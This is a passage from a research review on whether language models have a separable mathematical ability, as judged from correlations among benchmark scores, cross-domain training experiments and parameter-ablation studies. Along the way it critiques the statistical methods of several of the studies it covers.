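A weaker version of Kearns's claim is more plausible. The general factor might reflect all of a developer's effort, including the amount of training data, while the number of parameters measures only part of it. Training models to reason at length is another possible common cause. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a summary of Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe study, a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning, abstraction and the understanding of other minds improve in models that write out long chains of thought. Two math tests could therefore correlate among models of equal size because some of the models were trained to reason this way, but a math test and a logic test could correlate for the same reason.

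Cai and colleagues controlled for training data as well as size. In their framework, the levels θ of a model on the four dimensions are

θ = a + Bx

where a is the ability common to the model's family, x contains the logarithms of its size and of the amount of training data, along with their product, and B gives the effect of each. Even with these controls, one dimension was not enough. The AIC fell sharply between one dimension and three, and levelled off after four.

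GSM8K's strong loading on the dimension that MATH defines comes from this model, so it is the closest thing to a comparison of two math benchmarks at constant size. But the loadings apply to all of θ, which includes both the family's ability and the contribution from size and data. GSM8K could load on the MATH dimension partly because scores on the two benchmarks improve similarly with size. The data also contain little information for separating the two parts of θ, because there are few models per family. Cai and colleagues counted a fine-tuned model and its original as different families, so the 285 models belong to 170 families, an average of fewer than two per family.

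After accounting for size and data, the family ability defined by MATH correlated at more than 0.5 with the one defined by BBH. Families that are good at mathematics for their size therefore tend to be good at other reasoning too.

### Removing the release date

Krakauer asked how much of the general factor comes from all models improving over time. Among the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance. The second explained about 7% and separated the two math tests, grouping GSM8K with the coding test HumanEval, and MATH with the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond.

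Krakauer then subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated the remainders. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, but seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He took the negative correlations as a sign of trade-offs between abilities, hidden beneath the general factor. However, subtracting the component would produce most of this negative correlation whatever the benchmarks measured. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4.

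Krakauer's correction for release date avoids this problem. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlated the residuals. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores, which rose by between 9 (MMLU) and 34 (MATH) points a year. After the correction, the first component still captured 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations were positive, averaging 0.71. He compares this average with 0.82, which comes from a different set of benchmarks. Before the correction, the first component captured 90% of the variance in these five benchmarks, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87.

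The two math tests still did not form a pair.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation after removing date |
|---|---|
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.90 |
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.86 |
| MMLU and each of the others | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | 0.47 |

For the overall mean to be 0.71, the three pairs missing from the table, including GSM8K and MATH, must average about 0.59. GSM8K and MATH therefore probably correlate less with each other than either does with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If so, they still fail the test of discriminant validity after the correction for date.

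The straight line is a weak point in this analysis, because scores on an easy benchmark rise early and then level off, while scores on a hard one rise late. Suppose typical scores over three years are 50, 90 and 95 on an easy test and 10, 20 and 60 on a hard one. Fitting a straight line to each test leaves residuals of about −6, 12 and −6 on the easy test and 5, −10 and 5 on the hard one. These residuals have a correlation of −1, although scores on both tests rose every year. Two easy tests would have similar residuals and seem closely related. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier benchmarks in Krakauer's set, and MATH and GPQA Diamond the harder ones, so the shape of the curves could explain his two pairs. Fitting a curve to each benchmark, as Kearns did for size, would reduce the problem.

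Comparing models released at about the same time accounts for release date without fitting a line. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using every benchmark except GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
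| Since September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is named after this pattern, but its samples are far too small to establish it. With three models, only two components can have any variance, so the first must capture at least half of the variance. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large the first component becomes when benchmarks are unrelated. With seven models, it reached 64% or more in one out of 20 shuffles. The 64% from only four models is therefore uninformative, as is their average correlation of 0.43.

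He puts more weight on the fall between the second and third periods. With GPQA Diamond included, the share dropped from 92% to 77%, and he attributes the drop to real differences in design as developers began to specialise. These shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.9 and 0.7, calculated from seven models in each period. A single correlation of 0.9 from seven models has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.99, and averaging ten correlations from the same models narrows it only a little.

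The link between MATH and science is no more stable. After each period's own first component was removed, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 in the second period and 0.13 in the third. Krakauer's more secure result is that the first component was significant in every sample large enough to test, including the two periods with seven models. Models released within a few months of one another still differ in general performance, so progress over time cannot fully explain the general factor.

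### Models built on the same base

Most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of other models. A developer releases a base model, such as Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, and other people fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). All the versions inherit the base model's strengths and weaknesses. Kearns's 4,395 models therefore provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would, and a few popular base models that are good at mathematics could create a math factor by themselves.

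Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, identified the base model of 3,360 models on the leaderboard. For each of the eight most common bases, they ran a principal component analysis of the six benchmark scores. The three largest components spanned nearly the same space for five of the bases, but a different one for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Factors computed from the whole leaderboard therefore combine groups of models whose scores have different structures.

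Their main analysis compares only models with the same base. Such models have the same size and the same original training, so most of the differences between them come from fine-tuning. The researchers wanted to know whether improving one capability also improves another. They assumed that the scores reflect three capabilities, and that these have an order in which earlier ones can affect later ones but not the reverse. For the models built on base k,

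x = Gz and z = Aₖz + sₖ

where x is a model's list of scores and z its levels on the three capabilities. G converts capabilities into scores and is the same for every base. Aₖ contains the effects of capabilities on one another, which may differ between bases, and sₖ contains an independent source of variation for each capability.

For each base model, the researchers first found the sources using independent component analysis, which looks for combinations of scores that vary independently of one another. They then looked for one set of capabilities that could connect the scores to the sources for every base model. Finally, they tried every possible order of the sources and kept the one that came closest to satisfying the assumptions.

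The result for four base models (two versions of Llama 3 and two of Qwen2.5) was a chain of capabilities, from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematical reasoning. The researchers named each capability after the benchmarks it resembled most. BBH scores explained 94% of the variance in the first, IFEval scores 90% of the second, and scores on the hardest level of MATH nearly all of the third.

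Reading this chain as cause and effect requires strong assumptions: that the effects are linear and have no loops, that capabilities convert to scores in the same way for every base model, and that the sources of variation in the capabilities are nearly independent. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a fine-tuning dataset may contain both instructions and mathematics problems. If some developers use large, careful datasets of this kind and others use poor ones, instruction following and mathematics will improve together even if neither affects the other. Controlling for the base model does not remove this correlation, because it arises during fine-tuning.

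Jin and colleagues measured how far their solution departed from independent sources and found a small departure of 0.04, where 0 means none. That figure excludes Qwen2-7B, the fifth base model with a similar structure, which did not seem to follow the same pattern. They limit their causal conclusions to the four remaining base models, and the relations between capabilities and benchmarks fit some other base models poorly.

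The mathematical capability also tells us little new, because it is almost identical to the score on MATH, again the only math benchmark in the data. The second capability, "instruction following", combines IFEval with a weight of 0.93 and MATH with a weight of 0.77, so part of its link to "mathematical reasoning" connects MATH with itself. Taken literally, these weights imply that an improvement in mathematics alone would lower a model's IFEval score.

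The researchers checked the link by fine-tuning four base models on instruction-following data (about 500 examples, according to their 2025 blog post of the same title). The table gives the share of correct answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Base model | IFEval | MATH, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
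| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Instruction following improved greatly in all four models, but mathematics improved only in the two Qwen models. Jin and colleagues see this as support for the link from instruction following to mathematics, which their analysis had also found to be stronger in Qwen than in Llama. But the cause of the improvement is uncertain, because they did not test whether an equally small amount of fine-tuning on something else would have helped the Qwen models as much. In the blog post, they added two smaller base models to the main analysis. The link remained, but the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following.

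If the link is real, it weakens MATH as a measure of mathematics. Jin and colleagues suggest that some gains on MATH after fine-tuning come from following the required format or understanding the task better rather than from better mathematical reasoning. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains the connection between MATH and IFEval differently. It fitted a single factor to the leaderboard's six benchmarks, then added extra correlations between pairs of benchmarks until the fit was acceptable. One of these was between MATH and IFEval, and the study attributes it to the technical notation both require, such as LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas.

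Another extra correlation gives more support to a math factor. MATH scores correlated with MMLU-Pro scores more strongly than the single factor implied, and the math benchmark on the leaderboard's first version was similarly related to MMLU. The study, like Cai and colleagues, attributes this to the many questions in MMLU and MMLU-Pro that require mathematics. A math factor would produce this pattern, but so would a popular base model whose original training was unusually rich in mathematics and science. Repeating the analysis separately for each base model, as Jin and colleagues did in their own study, would help to distinguish these explanations.

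## Experiments that train or alter a model's mathematics

Correlations between benchmarks cannot show why models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, and a developer can improve a model only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers improve them all at once because customers want them all, so the general factor reflects how much work a developer has done.

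Burnham writes that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. AI history has examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models learned only to predict the next word of web text and still beat specialised systems at many language tasks. He thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence for the contingent world than the component on which Claude models stood out, but developers could spend that money even if such training carries over well to other tasks.

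Researchers can test whether the world is deep or contingent by changing one ability and measuring the rest. In a strictly deep world, training that improves math improves every other ability too. If researchers train one copy of a model on math and another on code, one copy must be at least as good as the other at both. In a strictly contingent world, math training doesn't change coding scores. The experiments so far contradict both extremes. Math training often improves coding, but it helps much less with logic puzzles or law, and some of the apparent transfer comes from models learning to present their answers properly.

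### Training on mathematics alone

Developers have two main ways to train a model on math problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods in a survey of more than 20 reasoning models. They calculated each model's average relative gain over its base model on a group of benchmarks, and from that a transferability index:

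gain = average of (new score − old score) / old score

index = 100 × gain on other tasks / gain on math

Nearly all the models had a positive index for other reasoning tasks, such as science and coding. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the index was negative for all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning in the published comparison, but positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning. These models also differed in their base models and training data, and the data for one pair included chemistry and business questions.

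For a controlled comparison, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 math problems. The supervised copy was trained to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, including their long reasoning. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
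| MATH 500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on math raised scores on all eight non-mathematical benchmarks in the study, as the deep explanation predicts. The size of the transfer is less certain, because the index depends heavily on benchmarks where the base model did badly. On ACPBench, a multiple-choice test of planning, the base model scored 10.7%, less than guessing should give, and the trained copies scored 65% to 69%. The published index for other reasoning is 80 for the reinforcement learning copy and 69 for the supervised one. Recalculated from the published scores without ACPBench, the indices are about 15 and zero. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions without the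 long reasoning, has an index of 742, mainly because its math scores improved so little.

The supervised copy's collapse on HaluEval probably doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge. The finished version of Qwen3-14B scored 70.7% on HaluEval when it answered directly and 5.5% when it reasoned first. When Huan and colleagues asked the supervised copy for a resignation email, it deliberated about the wording of the request and repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words). But long reasoning can't be the only cause, because the copy trained on solutions without it scored 3.3% on HaluEval.

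Short training may also have contributed. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found similarly weak transfer after one pass through about 20,000 math solutions, then continued training for eight passes. Scores on several other tasks fell at first, then rose above the base model's. For Qwen3-14B-Base, coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. Transfer was weaker in the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base, whose coding score rose by two points while its MATH 500 score rose by 13.

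Ren and colleagues also trained the 14B model on code instead of math, with the same schedule.

| | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| Trained on math | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| Trained on code | 60.3% | 66.9% |

Each copy is better at the subject it was trained on, which a single shared ability could not explain, but the difference on the AIME is less than two of its 30 problems and could be chance. The transfer between subjects is more striking, with code training producing 89% of the AIME gain that math training did, and math training producing 60% of the coding gain that code training did. By this comparison, mathematical ability is less distinct than coding ability.

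### Reinforcement learning in several subjects

Studies that cover more domains find the same asymmetry. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: math, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does) and tables of data. Math, code and science scores rose substantially after training in other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores improved mainly after training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had already seen a lot of math, code and science, so training on almost any reasoning problems helped them use what they had learned.

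Transfer also depended on difficulty. Training in other domains readily raised scores on MATH 500 but raised them much less on the harder AIME. Cheng and colleagues also compared training on all their math problems with training on only the harder ones. The harder set raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on the coding test HumanEval from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training can therefore improve hard mathematics while worsening easy coding, which would be impossible if both depended on a single ability.

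In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems in math, science, logic or puzzles. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | MATH 500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
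| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training improved MATH 500 scores almost as much as math training did. The logic-trained copy of the model scored 60.6% and the math-trained copy 66.3%. The logic problems all involved working out who is telling the truth, so they can't have taught the model algebra or geometry. Math training hardly improved logic scores. The math-trained copy scored only 30% on the logic test, against 98% for the logic-trained copy. The MATH 500 difference is slightly less than two standard errors, so these results are suggestive evidence against a single ability, and stronger evidence that skill at logic puzzles needs its own training.

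The order of training mattered too. A copy that learned science and then math scored 12.9 points lower on GPQA than one that learned only science. A copy that learned math and then science scored 2.5 points higher.

Transfer is weakest to subjects that depend on specialist knowledge. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the subjects covered by that training and fell by 3.2 points in others. The researchers then trained three copies of one small model, one each on math, code and knowledge-heavy questions. Training on math helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy questions did help with math and code.

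This small model had already learned to reason at length before the experiment, so math and code probably didn't help each other just by teaching it that skill. The lack of transfer to law and medicine is harder to interpret. Math problems contain no facts about either subject, so the model's general reasoning could improve without raising those scores much.

### Longer reasoning and better-formatted answers

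Some of the transfer to mathematics has little to do with mathematical ability. Yang and colleagues' base model scored about 40% on MATH 500 at the start of training, but the same base model scored 71.6% in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The difference of about 30 points must come from how the two teams prompted the model, limited its answers or graded them, and it is larger than any gain on MATH 500 in Yang's table. On GPQA, Yang's copies of the model started at 8% to 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option questions, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the grading program could recognise. Learning to give recognisable answers would raise the score whatever subject the training problems came from.

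Yin and colleagues started from higher scores, which leaves less room for this effect. They used reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from MATH's training set, rewarding correct answers. In another run, they used 5,000 ordinary chat requests, and a second model rewarded responses that people would probably prefer.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained on math | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
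| MATH 500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| HumanEval | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Math training now raises the MATH 500 score by 8 points instead of 26, and it no longer improves science scores. Even so, chat training improved MATH 500 as much as math training did. In an analysis of MATH 500 errors, correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer accounted for only 1.8% of the base model's answers. Math training lowered that figure to 0.6% and reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6%, so most of the improvement came from better reasoning. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, the reward model may have recognised correct reasoning in chat responses, so chat training may also have taught skills that mathematics needs.

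*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) separates the two effects in a different way. After reinforcement learning on counterexamples, Qwen3-4B's MATH 500 score rose from 13% to 65%, though much of that gain could come from better formatting. On GSM8K, where the model already formatted its answers correctly, the score rose from 83% to 88%. Supervised fine-tuning did not improve the GSM8K score.

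Training may transfer a way of working through problems. Ren and colleagues trained their 14B model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target using only basic arithmetic. The solutions contained long reasoning, including failed attempts and checks. The model's AIME score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, whereas training on varied math problems with the long reasoning removed raised it to only 17.0%. Persistence and checking also help with code and science, so they could produce wide transfer without any shared subject knowledge. They could also be part of the single ability that Burnham's deep explanation proposes. These experiments do not distinguish a general reasoning ability from a set of habits useful almost everywhere.

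Reinforcement learning may also do more to make existing abilities reliable than to create new ones. When Cheng and colleagues gave their trained 7B model and its base model many attempts at each AIME problem, the trained model's advantage disappeared at 64 attempts. The base model could already solve those problems occasionally. However, the trained model kept its advantage on a type of logic puzzle that was probably rare in its original training.

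### Disabling mathematical parameters

Researchers can also look for mathematical ability inside a model by disabling some of its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. If the model then fails at math but still does everything else, its mathematical ability is separable from its other abilities, at least in that sense.

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) identified such parameters by running a model on up to 500 math examples and calculating an importance score for each parameter:

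Sᵢⱼ = Σₖ |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼᵏ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the parameter and ‖Xⱼᵏ‖ is the strength of the signal it multiplies on example k. A parameter scores highly if it is large and acts on strong signals. The researchers calculated the same score on reading or general knowledge questions, then selected the parameters that were among the highest-scoring for math but not for the other task.

In Llama 3.2 1B, this left 1.5% to 1.8% of all parameters. Setting them to zero removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems. Scores on other math benchmarks, including MATH, also collapsed, while scores on common-sense tests mostly held up. Reading and general knowledge scores fell only about as much as when the researchers disabled the same number of parameters at random. Multiplying the parameters by a small factor such as 1.1 instead raised GSM8K performance by 4% to 17% across five models.

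This is the best experimental evidence for a separable mathematical ability, because scores on the math tests moved together and separately from scores on the other tests. The result probably overstates the separation somewhat, since the researchers tried eight cut-offs for the lists and reported the one that worked best for each model. The tests also differ in format. GSM8K requires a written solution in several steps, while the reading and knowledge tests are multiple choice. In a published example, the altered model's GSM8K solution was incoherent, not just wrong. The disabled parameters might therefore support any long chain of reasoning. However, scores on MathQA, a multiple-choice math test, also collapsed, which is evidence against this explanation.

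Later work suggests that the parameters have more to do with calculation than with mathematical reasoning. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on three models in English, German, French and Hindi, and again found that math scores changed much more than other scores. When strengthening the parameters turned a wrong answer into a right one, the reasoning usually stayed the same and the arithmetic improved. In Qwen3 4B, disabling a tiny set of them raised the English GSM8K score, mainly because the model formatted its answers better. The parameter sets for different languages overlapped only partly, whereas Christ and colleagues had found an overlap of about 95% between the sets for different random samples from one English benchmark. So some of the "math" parameters seem to depend on the language of the problem.

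*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing layers from a model can damage its arithmetic without a general loss of fluency. Removing a single layer could sharply lower GSM8K scores, while summaries of news articles suffered less. Accuracy on simple sums fell even in a test where the model did not have to write out any working. But the same kind of damage also lowered coding scores, so the effect was not specific to mathematics.

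Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, offer the most direct objection to the idea that models have a separate mathematical part. They searched three models for neurons (small processing units) that respond mainly to one subject. A neuron that responded equally to all four subjects tested would have 25% of its activity in each. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in any one subject, including quantitative questions. When the researchers compared English, code, Spanish and Chinese instead, about 1% of neurons passed the same threshold.

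They conclude that models develop specialised neurons only when the training text differs sharply, as Chinese does from English. However, disabling the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for a subject lowered scores by an average of 12 to 18 points in that subject and 3 to 8 points in the others, beyond the effect of random damage. The subjects were therefore separated, but only weakly. The results are also compatible with Christ and colleagues' findings, because a few parameters can matter mainly for math even if every neuron they connect to is active in all subjects.

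Armstrong and colleagues' most informative result for benchmarks is that, in all three models, removing the code neurons lowered the GSM8K score by 16 to 24 points more than random damage did. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, solved 37% of the problems when intact, 29% after random damage and 5% without its code neurons. Mathematics and coding may therefore share parts of the model, which would help explain why training on one improves the other. But the comparison had no separate category for mathematical text, so a neuron that responds to digits and symbols in both equations and programs would count as a code neuron, even if it matters just as much for mathematics.

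Damaging a specialised model gives weaker evidence of a distinct mathematical ability unless the model's other abilities survive. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam (2026) found that models built for math or code failed completely after losing about 10% of their neurons, the ones most specific to their task. The models clearly needed these neurons, but may have needed them to produce any sensible text.

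### From altered models to ordinary ones

If training raised every math score and no others, the experiment would show that a developer can improve mathematics separately in that model. This would not by itself establish a math factor among ordinary models, because a factor also requires developers to differ in how much they do this.

Suppose a general factor makes all math and history tests correlate at 0.64. Half of all developers, regardless of how good their models are in general, then add training that raises both math scores by one standard deviation, which adds 0.25 to the variance of each math test. The math tests now correlate with each other at (0.64 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.71 and with the history tests at 0.64 / √1.25 = 0.57, so a math factor has appeared. If every developer adds the same training, all the correlations return to 0.64 and the factor disappears, even though the training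 raises math scores by as much as before.

Wide transfer limits the size of a math factor but does not rule one out. In Ren's experiment, training on code rather than math gave an AIME score only 6 points lower, while training on math rather than code gave a LiveCodeBench score 12 points lower. Differences in emphasis between developers would then produce a clearer coding factor than math factor. Even so, Hardy and colleagues' MATH factor varied with the type of training.

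The deep explanation fits how mathematics responds to training on code, logic and chat. The contingent explanation fits logic and puzzles better, since models needed practice on those tasks to do well. It may also fit mathematics at an earlier stage of training. Cheng's and Yang's teams both suspect that math scores are easy to raise because developers had already trained the base models on so much mathematics. If so, developers did the separate work that Burnham describes before these experiments began, and most of the models in them had already benefited from it.
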